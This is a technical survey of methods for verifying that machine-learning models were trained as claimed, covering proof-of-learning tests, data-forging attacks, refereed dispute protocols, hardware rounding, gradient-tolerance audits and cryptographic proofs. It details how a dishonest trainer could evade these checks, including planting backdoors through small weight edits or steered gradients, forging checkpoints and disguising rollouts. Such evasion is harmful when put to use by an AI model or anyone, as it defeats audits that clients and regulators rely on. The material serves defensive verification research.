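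The trainer must have the data before it can compute the seed. If the data arrive in large instalments, it can compute a new seed for each. The scheme does not work for reinforcement learning, because the data are generated only during training.

### A short-lived trace of recent data

Forgers can also invent checkpoints. Choi and colleagues found a way to detect these without any training, using a model's tendency to do unusually well, for a while, on texts it has just seen.

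A language model's loss on a text is low when the model predicts the text well. For a text d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

The held-out texts come from the same collection, but the trainer does not train on them. It cannot choose them, because the seed sets the order of the texts and the held-out ones come last. M is close to zero for a typical text the model has not seen. It jumps when the model trains on the text, then gradually declines as the model trains on others. On average, M for a segment's texts is therefore highest at the checkpoint saved right after that segment, a peak that an invented checkpoint lacks.

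The verifier can also use the jump in M over a segment to check whether the trainer used the required order. The verifier finds the median jump for texts drawn from the whole training set, then counts how many texts from the claimed segment have a larger jump. If the claimed order were false, each text would have a 50% chance of having a larger jump, and 65 or more out of 100 would do so less than 0.2% of the time.

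A similar comparison estimates what fraction of a segment's texts the trainer skipped. It uses a cutoff below which 10% of the held-out texts' jumps fall. Few texts that the model has trained on will have jumps that small. Suppose 1% do, and the trainer secretly skipped half of the segment. The skipped texts will behave like held-out texts, so 10% of them will fall below the cutoff, along with 1% of the other half. Together these make up 5.5% of the segment. Dividing 5.5% by the 10% for held-out texts gives 0.55, a slight overestimate of the half that the trainer skipped.

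Choi and colleagues treat this ratio as an upper limit on the skipped share, assuming that the trainer skips texts at random. They note that in practice the ratio can be slightly below the true share.

### Tests on GPT-2 and Pythia

For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 18,000 steps, which divided the training into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. EleutherAI, Pythia's developer, had released the exact order of the training data.

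The peak appeared in the right place for GPT-2, including in a run that went through the data twice. When Choi and colleagues replaced the true data order with a random one, the pattern disappeared. The effect was clearer in larger Pythia models, but it weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low. For the last checkpoints of the smallest model, a small sample of texts often did not show the peak at the right checkpoint, but the peak was still clear for the largest model.

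They then forged parts of the GPT-2 transcript. The table shows the two signs a verifier can look for without replaying anything.

| Forgery | Overfitting test | Change in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a different run after checkpoint 9 | Traces of earlier data suddenly vanish | Large jump |
| Checkpoints after the fifth interpolated between it and the final weights | No peak at the right checkpoint | Jump split into small steps |
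| 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's texts skipped | Estimated skipped share rises | – |
| 50% more web text added to one segment | No sign | Larger than in nearby segments |
| 5% more text, taken from GitHub, added to one segment | No sign | Larger than in nearby segments |

Choi and colleagues chose the interpolated checkpoints so that the held-out loss looked normal, but a sample of 1% of the texts was enough to detect them. A forger could recreate the peaks by briefly training each interpolated checkpoint on the claimed segment. Choi and colleagues point out that this would change the weights a lot, which might itself reveal the forgery.

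The estimate of skipped texts consistently separated honest segments from those with as little as 5% missing, again using 1% of the texts. The estimate is only an upper limit, so a high value does not prove that the trainer skipped anything, and the verifier has to replay the segment to find out.

### What the 1.3% covers

Choi and colleagues write that their methods can add "as little as 1.3% of the original training run's compute". In that case, the verifier computes losses on 1% of each segment's texts at two checkpoints, and on equally large samples of held-out texts and of texts from the rest of the training set. This amounts to four loss calculations per hundred training texts. Each takes about a third as much computation as a training step on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3%.

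The figure leaves out replays, which the full protocol always requires. The verifier replays every suspicious segment and a few random ones. In the GPT-2 run, each replay adds one eighteenth (5.6%) of the training computation, so three replays bring the total to about 18%.

If the trainer used specialised or proprietary machines, the verifier may be unable to replay anything. The preprint suggests, as future work, that the trainer could rerun a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier would then apply the same tests to the new checkpoints and repeat the procedure until a piece was small enough for the verifier to check by itself.

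### Additions that escape

The overfitting test cannot reveal data that the trainer never declared, because the verifier does not know which texts to test. The verifier has to rely on how far the weights moved in each segment. If the trainer adds data to every segment, no segment's change looks unusual, but replaying almost any segment will expose the addition. If the trainer adds a lot of data to one segment, the weights move unusually far in that segment. Dropping declared texts to bring the change back to its normal size risks failing the test for skipped data.

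Choi and colleagues acknowledge a gap between these cases. Added data goes undetected if it is confined to a few segments, is too small to change the weights noticeably, and is not in a segment chosen for random replay. If one of 18 segments is altered, replaying three at random will catch it only one time in six.

The smallest addition in the table, the 5% from GitHub, was about 25 million tokens, or nearly 200 novels at roughly 130,000 tokens each. Choi and colleagues therefore write that the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. The preprint reported that replays could detect "even small amounts" of added data, whereas the final version claims only that large additions, or additions from a different source, cause a larger change in the weights.

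Choi and colleagues describe other ways to evade the tests. A trainer might temporarily use a lower learning rate than it reports, so that extra data changes the weights less. The tests would also miss small direct edits to the weights, which could insert a backdoor. The experiments covered only language models, so the overfitting may not occur in other kinds of model. Image models, which are often trained on a small dataset many times over, may need a different test.

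### Different batches, nearly the same step

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular examples from a trained model, for instance because European data protection law lets people withdraw their data. The surest method is to retrain without those examples. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) found that a dishonest trainer could leave the model unchanged and still produce evidence that it had retrained, and that evidence would hold up even if the verifier replayed every segment.

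The trick works because a training step depends on its batch only through an average. With b examples in the batch, the new weights are

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η × (g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x_b)) / b

where g(x) is the gradient for example x and η is the learning rate. Another batch with the same average gradient would lead to the same weights. A trainer who wants to disown an example can find every step that used it and replace the batch with one that leaves it out. The checkpoints stay as they are. If every replay ends within the tolerance, the log passes as the record of a run that never used the example. The infinitesimal update attack also exploits the tolerance, but its checkpoints are invented, whereas these come from real training.

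Larger batches make such a replacement easier to find. The average gradient of a large random batch is close to the average over the whole data source, so two large batches from the same source produce similar steps. Thudi and colleagues proved that for any fixed tolerance above zero, the probability of a match approaches 1 as the batches grow.

Their practical method is a simple search, which Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. The forger draws many random batches from the permitted examples, computes the step each would produce, and keeps the batch whose step ends closest to the recorded weights. The forger must repeat this for every batch that contains the unwanted example, which is one per epoch.

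Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither a model's final weights nor a log of its training can prove that an example was absent from the training data. A trainer can only show that it ran a particular algorithm, and they suggest using verifiable computation to do this.

*Forgeability and Membership Inference Attacks* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2022) applied the idea to disputes about membership. A membership inference attack uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular record was in its training data. Someone might use one to accuse a company of training on their data without permission. The company could respond with a training log that omits the record. If the log passes verification, a court would have to weigh a statistical estimate against an apparently complete history of the training.

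The seed rule blocks this response if the company had to follow the rule from the start. Removing the record changes the dataset, which changes the seed and therefore the order of the batches, so the old checkpoints no longer match. If the model was trained without the rule, the response works only if the substitute batches reproduce the recorded steps closely enough.

### How close the substitutes come

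*zkUnlearner* (2025) separates exact forgery, in which the substitute batch has the same gradient as the original, from approximate forgery, in which the two gradients differ slightly. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues show that exact forgery is often impossible. They give conditions that a verifier can check efficiently at a recorded checkpoint. If these hold, no other set of training examples produces exactly the same weights at that step.

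The conditions held at every sampled checkpoint. *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (Baluta, 2023) lists 25 checkpoints of LeNet-5, 25 of a small ResNet and five of a small VGG, another type of image-recognition network, all at a fixed precision of 26 bits. The same checkpoints had counted as forgeable under the earlier work's methods, because its definition of forgeability allowed a small error.

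Baluta and colleagues argue that small numerical errors matter because they grow during training. In one of their experiments, differences of 10⁻¹⁴, caused only by adding numbers in a different order, made two runs diverge within five epochs. This is a good reason to be suspicious of approximate matches.

Suliman and colleagues object that if exact agreement is required, a verifier with different hardware would reject honest trainers too. They think requiring it is fair if the verifier has the original seeds, software and hardware, and may be necessary for medical models. Otherwise the verifier needs a tolerance, and a forgery succeeds only if its error is about as small as the errors in honest replays. Suliman and colleagues measured whether forgeries' errors are that small, which the earlier papers on substitute batches had not done.

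They trained four networks, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, on tables, images and text. To measure the error that arises even when the training record is honest, they replayed each recorded step ten times from its recorded start and took the largest distance between the result and the next checkpoint. With 32-bit numbers, this distance never exceeded about 10⁻⁶. They then ran the published attacks on the same records.

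When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times that of an honest replay, for both 32-bit numbers and the 16-bit format float16. Honest replays are less exact in bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, but the forgeries' error was still about 100 times larger. A verifier who had measured the error of honest replays would have caught all of these forgeries.

Replacing a single example in a batch produced an error between about ten and nearly 100,000 times that of an honest replay. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, though, the best substitutes came within a factor of ten, and some were no worse than an honest replay. The error depended on the model's loss on the example. Once the model predicts an example well, the example's gradient is small, and the forger can swap in another well-predicted example with almost no effect on the batch's average gradient. Early in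 training, gradients are large and a good substitute is hard to find. Since the forger has to replace the example in every epoch, the forgery is likely to be detectable in the early steps.

Choosing the tolerance remains difficult. For a small digit-recognition network, the error for an honest trainer was about 10⁻⁸ when the verifier used the same type of graphics processor, and 10⁻⁷ when it used a different type. Deterministic operations eliminated the error between processors of the same type but raised it to 10⁻⁶ between different types. A verifier that set the tolerance at the 10⁻⁸ it measured on its own processor would reject an honest trainer using a different type. Raising the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ to be safe could let some of the better single-example substitutes pass.

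### Substitutes made to order

These attacks all pick substitutes from existing data. A forger could instead construct new examples with the required gradient. Suliman and colleagues show that for simple networks this amounts to solving a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. Most of these solutions are useless because they have impossible pixel values or labels that are partly one class and partly another. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a valid solution may be computationally infeasible, even for very simple models, but have no proof.

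*The Measure of Deception* (2025) bounds the volume of data points that could stand in for a given one. Under further assumptions about how the data are distributed, these bounds imply that a randomly drawn point is extremely unlikely to be one of them. But a forger could design a point deliberately instead of drawing one at random, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

The forgeries published so far fail against a verifier who has the trainer's type of hardware and has measured the honest error, except possibly for single examples in low-precision training. All the measurements come from networks with fewer than six million weights, and it is unknown whether better forgeries exist.

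### Proving inclusion and proving exclusion

To prove that it used certain data, a trainer only has to account for the training segments that contain the data. The verifier has the texts, so it can look for signs that the model was trained on them and replay those segments if the signs are unclear. This approach suits claims such as a trainer's claim that it used a required set of safety examples.

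Proving that a model did not learn from certain data requires accounting for everything it was trained on. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to manage training data, gives the example of a developer who trains a model first on a privately scraped dataset and then on the trust's data. The record of training on the trust's data would be genuine but would omit the private data. The proposal relies on proof-of-learning to rule this out.

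The seed rule doesn't stop a trainer who plans the deception in advance. The trainer could compute the seed from a clean dataset, then replace a declared book with a forbidden one in the batches during training. The data order and starting weights would still match the declared data. The declared book would leave no trace in the model, but a verifier who samples 1% of the texts would probably not test it. To detect the swap, the verifier would then have to replay one of the affected segments with a tight enough tolerance.

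Baluta presented the unforgeability test in a 2023 seminar as a way for courts to resolve artists' claims that companies had trained models on their work. The test could show that only one set of examples fits a recorded step. A court would still need a complete record of the run, including the conditions needed to replay it exactly, and would have to check every step at which the work might have appeared. Signed records that a verifier can query about particular data, as in Liu and Sharma's system, make the search easier but don't make it easier to prove that the records are complete.

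Even an exact replay of the whole run cannot show which of two identical examples was used. Thudi and colleagues ask what should happen if two people contribute the same example and one of them withdraws it. Training on either copy gives the same weights, so the trainer can claim to have used the copy from the person who still consents, and the computation would look the same whether or not the claim was true.

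## Settling disputes by finding the first step on which two runs differ

A verifier who accepts any replay that matches within a tolerance can also accept some forged records, as the attacks on proof-of-learning showed. If honest machines always produced identical results, any difference between two records of the same run would prove that one of them was wrong. A third party could then find out which one with very little computation.

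Cryptographers call this arrangement refereed delegation. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a client who gives the same task to several servers and can determine the correct answer as long as at least one is honest. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), reports tests with ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), one of these protocols is now in commercial use.

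### Twenty rounds for a million steps

Suppose a trainer and an auditor have each run the same million training steps and ended with different weights. Each hashed the training state after every step and built a Merkle tree over the hashes. A judge who can run only a step or so has to decide between them.

The judge asks each party for the two hashes directly below its root and checks that they combine to give the root, so that neither party can change its record during the search. If the left-hand hashes differ, the runs diverged in the first half, and the judge continues there. If they match, the first half is identical in both runs, and the judge continues in the second half. Each round halves the number of steps in question:

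1,000,000 → 500,000 → 250,000 → … → 1

This takes 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. With 32-byte hashes, the judge receives about 2.5 kilobytes in total.

At the end of the search, the judge might know that the parties agree on the state after step 618,203 but not after step 618,204. One of them sends the state they agree on. The judge checks it against the hash they agreed on, runs one step, and hashes the result. Any party whose hash differs from the judge's computed that step incorrectly. The judge can ignore the later steps, because the parties started them from different states and would get different results even if both computed them correctly.

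A spot-check that replayed 300 of the million steps would find a single false step 0.03% of the time, whereas this search is certain to find it. But the auditor has to run the whole computation first.

### Who reruns the computation

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) applies the search to model training that a client pays a company to do. "Optimistic" means that the client accepts the model unless there is a reason to challenge it. A suspicious client hires an auditor, who trains the model again from the beginning. If the auditor's root differs from the trainer's, the search begins, and a trainer who does not answer in time fails the audit.

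The method therefore saves the judge's computation but not the auditor's. It takes less computation than running everything twice only because most models go unchallenged. For those models, the only assurance is that the trainer could have been caught. A client who challenged one model in twenty at random would pay for about 5% extra training on average.

At least one party must also be honest. If the trainer and auditor report the same false result, there is no dispute. If they report different false results, the judge catches one of them and accepts the other's result. Adding more parties makes it more likely that at least one is honest. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes how to repeat the search when many parties disagree. Each search eliminates at least one party, so the number of searches never exceeds the number of parties, and an honest party survives them all.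 But the honest party's work grows with the number of rivals, so a large group of false claimants can delay the outcome.

This method assumes that two honest parties get exactly the same result. They usually don't when they run ordinary training software on two different graphics processors, so the judge would find a first difference even though both runs were honest.

### Why two graphics processors disagree

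A 16-bit floating-point number holds only about three significant digits. Near 65,504, the largest value in the common FP16 format, neighbouring values are 32 apart. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, use this to show that the order of an addition can change its result:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −65,503. FP16 cannot represent that number, so the processor rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

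A graphics processor splits long sums among many small computing units. The number and size of these units and the delays in fetching data from memory differ between models, so the same program may add the same numbers in a different order. Badash and colleagues give a sum of four products whose exact value is 0.002. An Nvidia A100 returned 0.0020 and an Nvidia L40S returned 0.

Random numbers can differ between processors too. Srivastava and colleagues found that five types of processor produced identical random numbers from the same seed only when they generated at most 40,960 at a time. One type deviated at 40,961 and another at 69,633. The researchers solved this by generating long lists in shorter pieces.

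The simplest remedy is to use the same type of processor for both runs, as in volunteer computing. The software versions generally have to match too, as *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes. *EigenAI* (2026), a system for running finished models, requires a single processor type. For training, this rule would exclude any auditor who owns different hardware.

### Recording the rounding choices

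Srivastava and colleagues wanted to let the trainer and auditor use different processors. Results from different processors first differ in their last digits, so the method computes each layer of the network with 64-bit numbers and rounds the output to 32 bits before passing it to the next layer. Two outputs that differ only in the last digits nearly always round to the same 32-bit number.

The exceptions are enough to make the runs diverge. Suppose, for simplicity, that both machines round to one decimal place. The trainer computes 0.3499999 and rounds it down to 0.3, while the auditor computes 0.3500001 and rounds it up to 0.4. Rounding has increased the difference from 0.0000002 to 0.1, and this larger difference carries over into the next layer. In the experiments, rounding alone did not stop the runs from diverging.

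The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. But copying every choice would cause new errors. If the trainer computes 0.2999999 and rounds it up to 0.3, the auditor may compute 0.3000001, and rounding that up would give 0.4. So the trainer records a direction only for values near the midpoint between two neighbouring rounded values, and marks all others to be rounded normally. The log has one entry (up, down or normal) for every number that a layer outputs, and five entries fit in a byte.

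Srivastava and colleagues tested the method by training ResNet-50 (23 million weights) from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million weights) on Shakespeare. They used Nvidia A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti processors. The trainer's and auditor's weights matched exactly in every pairing.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| One step without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| One step for the trainer | 28 s | 11 s |
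| One step for the auditor | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed log per step | 96 MB | 20 MB |

The slowdown is 17% to 38% for the trainer and 29% to 69% for the auditor. It may be much larger compared with ordinary training, because the baseline in the first row seems to have already used 64-bit arithmetic, which is slow on these processors. That would explain why a step took 24 seconds for 64 small images.

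Storage is the main limitation. At 96 megabytes per step, 100 epochs of ResNet-50 would produce a log of about 7.5 terabytes. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that, for GPT-2, proof-of-learning would take more than 140 times as much space as their log, but this assumes saving the model after every step. Saving it every 150 steps would take about as much space as the log.

The auditor needs almost none of what the trainer stores. For ResNet-50, it corrected its rounding about 25 times per step, out of roughly 456 million entries. When Srivastava and colleagues rounded off five more bits, neither network needed any corrections, and rounding off six left accuracy unchanged. But a trainer can't know in advance that no value will fall near a midpoint, so it still has to keep the log.

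A dishonest trainer could also misuse the log. If it knows the auditor's processor, it can find the values that lie near a midpoint on both machines and choose which way each one rounds. With n such values, it can choose among 2ⁿ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this choice gives the trainer little power, because every one of these models comes from the correct data and settings. The weights of two GPT-2 or ResNet-50 runs on different processors were about 1.1 apart, compared with 133 for runs that used the data in a different order.

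The published procedure seems to let a false log shift almost any number by one unit in its last digit, because the auditor follows every recorded rounding direction without checking that its own value is near a midpoint. The auditor could prevent this by making that check before following the log.

### Fixing the order of operations

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) prevents the differences with a software library, RepOps, that makes every processor add numbers in the same order. When a network multiplies two matrices, each entry of the result is a sum of many products. RepOps computes different entries in parallel but adds the products within each entry one at a time, in a fixed order.

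This needs no log and no 64-bit arithmetic. It also avoids the rounding logs' assumption that differences between processors always stay within the extra digits. Arun and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee that they will.

The disadvantage is that processors can do less work in parallel. On an A100, training a Llama model with a billion weights took 67% longer than with standard software, and on an older T4 it took 374% longer. Training DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights, took 312% longer on the A100, because small matrices leave more of the processor idle. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-weight Llama model took 126% longer. If two trainers each take 67% longer, the client pays for about 3.3 times the original computation.

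These figures are for a single processor and 32-bit numbers. Developers usually train large models with 16-bit numbers on many processors. Arun and colleagues leave training on several processors to future work. They implemented only the 32-bit format because processors follow a common standard for it more consistently, but the fixed order should work for 16-bit numbers too.

### Narrowing the dispute to one operation

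*Verde* also changes the search so that the trainers hash fewer checkpoints. Hashing the weights and optimizer state of the eight-billion-weight model takes about 15 seconds on a desktop processor, so doing it after each of a million steps would take 174 days. Instead, the trainers save and hash a limited number of checkpoints, say 100, and the judge finds the first one on which they disagree. The trainers then rerun the segment before that checkpoint and record 100 new checkpoints within it.

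In a training run of a million steps, the first checkpoints are 10,000 steps apart, the next 100 steps apart, and the last one step apart. The judge finds the disputed step in three rounds instead of 20, and each trainer reruns 10,100 steps, or about 1% of the run. With 20 checkpoints per round instead of 100, storage falls from a few terabytes to a few hundred gigabytes, but each trainer reruns more than 5% of the steps.

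Even one training step may be too much for the judge, because the model and the intermediate results may not fit in its memory. Arun and colleagues therefore continue the search inside the step. A step consists of a known sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications, and the trainers hash the inputs and outputs of each. The judge compares these hashes to find the first operation on which the trainers disagree. There are three possible reasons for the disagreement:

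- The trainers performed different operations. The judge looks up which one the client's model requires.
- They used different inputs. The inputs come from an earlier operation or from the checkpoint, on which they agree, so the judge can check which input matches the agreed hash.
- They got different outputs from the same inputs. The judge performs the operation.

Only the last case requires the judge to compute anything beyond hashes. Arun and colleagues estimate that running a single operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose a similar contest between two servers to check a finished model's answers.

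The judge may not even need a graphics processor. Badash and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the rounding logs, worked out how three generations of Nvidia processors add numbers when multiplying matrices. They gave the hardware sums in which some terms were large and cancelled out while the rest were tiny. If the result included the tiny terms, the processor must have added the large ones separately first. They reconstructed the order of addition by repeating this with different groups of terms, and further tests showed how the processors round.

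Their program then reproduced the results bit for bit on an ordinary processor for 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. It works with 16-bit and 8-bit formats and doesn't slow down the trainer. The verifier only has to know which graphics processor the trainer used. An ordinary processor takes far longer to multiply large matrices, so the program seems better suited to a judge checking one operation than to an auditor repeating a whole run.

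### Accepting small differences in the gradients

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses spot-checks and a tolerance, as proof-of-learning does, but sets the tolerance differently. The system is for companies that pay a provider to fine-tune an existing model. The provider commits to states saved at regular intervals, and each member of a committee replays the same randomly selected intervals on its own hardware.

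A replay ends with weights slightly different from the recorded ones. The committee member computes the gradient on the same batch at both sets of weights and subtracts one gradient from the other, which gives one difference for each trained weight. Su and colleagues argue that gradients reveal changes that matter for the training objective even when the weights have changed little.

To find out how much honest runs can differ, they replayed training on nine types of Nvidia processor and one from AMD. They took the largest difference for each weight and summarized these differences as 23 percentiles, such as the value that 90% of them stay below. They then multiplied each percentile by three to set limits with a safety margin. A replay passes only if all 23 of its own percentiles stay under these limits, for both absolute and relative differences. A single overall distance, such as the one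 in proof-of-learning, could hide a large error in a few weights.

Without the safety factor, a boundary measured on the first 100 steps rejected at most 0.43% of the next 3,000 honest steps. With the factor, the rate was usually lower. The worst result was a 1.1% rejection rate for honest intervals, when the boundary was measured on one dataset and applied to another. At that rate, an audit of 25 intervals would fail about a quarter of honest providers, if one rejection is enough to fail a provider and rejections are independent.

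### How much OVIG detects

Su and colleagues first tried four ways of cheating: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, and altering the input data. They tested each on a language model, a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator. The committee's check rejected every falsified interval and no honest ones. At the shortest interval, the differences were typically at least 700 times larger than the boundary allowed.

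They then tested a provider who knows the boundary and tries to stay within it while adding a small extra term to the gradient at each step, to push the model towards a chosen wrong answer. With no checks, this attack changed 86% of the targeted answers of Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights, and 100% of those of the two classifiers. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when the provider had to pass proof-of-learning's distance check, with a tolerance based on the same kind of honest replays.

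| Steps between checkpoints | BERT (text) | Qwen3-4B (text) | ResNet-152 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

When the provider had to stay within OVIG's boundary instead, it changed none of the targeted answers at any of these intervals. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the tampering. In a separate experiment, an attack on ten images changed all ten predictions but lowered the classifier's overall accuracy only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

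Because the boundary still works at intervals of 2,000 steps, the provider doesn't need to save many checkpoints. Su and colleagues consider a million-step run that fine-tunes one layer of Qwen3-4B, with 24.9 million weights. They estimate that the provider would store 46 gibibytes, compared with about 91 tebibytes if it saved every step, and that a committee of five, each checking 5% of the intervals, would add 14.3% to the computation. The five members together repeat 25% of the run, so the 14.3% estimate implies that a replayed step takes little more than half as long as an original one.

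In the same setting, Su and colleagues calculate that rounding logs would add 4.75 times as much computation and take over 1,000 times as much storage. This comparison favours their system because OVIG saves only the weights of the one layer being trained, while a rounding log has to cover every layer of the model.

### What the tolerance gives up

An exact replay detects any change in the result. OVIG covers only what Su and colleagues call "gradient-visible deviations", changes large enough to push the gradient differences past the boundary. They don't prove that smaller changes are harmless. Their evidence for this is that the strongest attack they tried failed, but proof-of-learning also withstood its inventors' attacks before others found better ones.

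The provider could attack this check by changing weights that have no influence on the batch it uses. For example, some language models use a table to convert each input token into a list of numbers. If the provider is training this table, it could alter the entry for a rare token that doesn't appear in the batch. The change wouldn't affect the gradients on that batch, so the check as described would accept it. The provider would know which token to choose because the order of the data is public from the start. Comparing the weights as well as the gradients would make this attack harder.

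Like any spot-check, OVIG can also miss false results. A committee that checks 25 of the 500 intervals in a million-step run will miss a single false one 95% of the time. Like Zhao and colleagues' protocol, OVIG relies on financial penalties to deter cheating, and it requires most of the committee to be honest.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces its own training data by writing answers to a set of problems. A program scores the answers, and the next update makes high-scoring ones more likely. To replay such a training step from the beginning, a verifier would have to generate the same answers again.

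Small numerical differences can prevent this. To choose the next token, the program assigns each candidate a part of the interval from 0 to 1, with a width proportional to the candidate's probability, and draws a random number from that interval. If the border between two candidates is at 0.5999999 on one machine and 0.6000001 on another, a draw of 0.6 selects a different token on each. All later tokens may then differ too.

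Unless the machines produce identical results, the trainer has to record the generated text along with the scores. It also has to record which checkpoint generated each answer, because many systems keep generating text while training continues, so the answers come from a slightly older model. The verifier can then treat the answers as an ordinary batch and replay the update. But this does not show that the model generated the answers, since the trainer could have written them itself.

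Decentralised projects face this problem because they pay strangers to generate the answers. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a network that trained a model with 1.5 billion weights in this way. The validators recompute the score and run the recorded text through their own copy of the model, which takes much less time than generating it. At 16 positions, they compare a four-byte summary of the model's internal activations with the one the participant sent, allowing for small hardware differences. TopLoc, which the company Prime Intellect used in a similar project, works on the same principle. Some participants got around this check by writing the text with a smaller model and then running it through the correct one to get the right activations. Others inserted hints about the solution into the first few tokens. Templar Research therefore added a test of the probabilities that the correct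 model assigns to the tokens, since text from another source usually contains more low-probability tokens. This test sometimes flags honest work, so the validators ban a participant only if many of its answers fail. It also can't show that an answer was the model's first attempt, so a participant who generated ten answers and sent only the best would probably pass.

Outside tools make replay even harder. If the model searches the web while working on a problem, the same search may return different pages a month later, so the trainer has to record every response as well as every request. The verifier can rerun a calculator or software tests from a saved copy, but it has to trust the trainer's record of a web search unless the search service signed its response at the time.

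## Cryptographic proofs of training

Replay requires a verifier with suitable hardware and access to the trainer's data and weights. A cryptographic proof of training removes both requirements. The trainer does extra computation to produce a file showing that its training steps were correct, and anyone can check the file with very little work. If the file is a zero-knowledge proof, it reveals nothing about the weights or the data except that the claim is true. For large models, producing the proof still takes far too much computation.

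### Freivalds' check

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying matrices, and a matrix product is much easier to check than to compute. Suppose the prover claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. In the 1970s the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds pointed out that a verifier can pick a random list of n numbers, r, and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

Multiplying two n × n matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. Multiplying a matrix by a list of n numbers takes only n², and the test does this three times. For n = 10,000, the verifier needs 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion, about 3,300 times fewer.

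Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (1, 2), Br is (17, 23), and multiplying this by A gives (63, 143). If the prover claims the correct product as C, Cr is also (63, 143) and the claim passes. If the prover claims 51 instead of 50, Cr is (63, 145) and the claim fails. But a prover who knows r in advance can claim 45 and 49 for the second row and still pass, because 45 + 2 × 49 is also 143. The prover therefore has to commit to C before the verifier picks r.

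A false product passes only if the errors in every row cancel. Suppose one entry of C is wrong, and the verifier has already picked all of r except the number that multiplies this entry. At most one value of that last number makes the errors in the row cancel. If the verifier draws each number from a million possible values, the false product passes with probability at most one in a million. This holds whether one entry is wrong or all 100 million are, whereas a spot-check would almost certainly miss a single wrong entry. Like the random powers in Pietrzak's protocol for prime searches, the random numbers in r merge many claims into one while making errors unlikely to cancel.

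The check needs exact arithmetic. With floating-point numbers, rounding would make the two sides differ slightly even if the product were computed honestly, and a small false change to the product could be mistaken for rounding error.

### From one product to a whole network

Freivalds' verifier has to read all three matrices, which a trainer with private weights will not allow. The sum-check protocol, published by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan in 1992, reduces the check to one number from each matrix. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains how the protocol applies to a language model.

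The protocol first turns each list of numbers into a polynomial. For example, if the entries of the list (1, 2, 3, 4) are labeled 00, 01, 10 and 11, the polynomial X(a, b) = 1 + 2a + b gives the right entry for each label. It can also be evaluated at other points, such as X(3, 5) = 12. Two different lists have different polynomials, and over a large enough range these differ at almost every point, so a verifier who compares them at one random point will almost certainly notice the difference.

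Suppose the prover claims that multiplying (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8) entry by entry and adding the products gives 70. Every entry of a matrix product is a sum of this kind. The polynomial for the second list is W(a, b) = 5 + 2a + b.

1. The prover adds up the products for b = 0 and b = 1 but leaves a as a variable. It sends the result, 17 + 28a + 8a².
2. The verifier checks that the values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 17 and 53, add up to 70. It then picks a random a, say 3, for which the polynomial gives 173.
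3. The prover now has to show that the products for a = 3 add up to 173. It sends 77 + 18b + b².
4. The verifier checks that 77 + 96 = 173, picks b = 5, and gets 192.
5. The verifier obtains X(3, 5) = 12 and W(3, 5) = 16, and accepts because 12 × 16 = 192.

A cheat who claims 71 must send a false polynomial in the first round, such as 17 + 29a + 8a². Two different quadratic polynomials agree at two points at most, so a random a almost always leaves the cheat with another false claim to defend. Here a = 3 gives 176 instead of the true 173. The claim stays false until the last step, where the true values of X and W expose it. The system that Liang and colleagues describe calculates modulo a prime of about 255 bits, so the cheat has practically no chance of getting a random value at which the two polynomials agree.

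For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, the protocol takes 14 rounds, because 2¹⁴ is the first power of two above 10,000. The prover sends three numbers per round, or 42 in total.

To check a whole network, the verifier starts with a claim about the final output and works backwards. The sum-check for the last layer reduces this claim to two smaller ones, about the layer's weights and its input. That input is the previous layer's output, so the verifier can repeat the procedure there. At the end, the only claims left concern the original data and the stored weights, each at a single random point.

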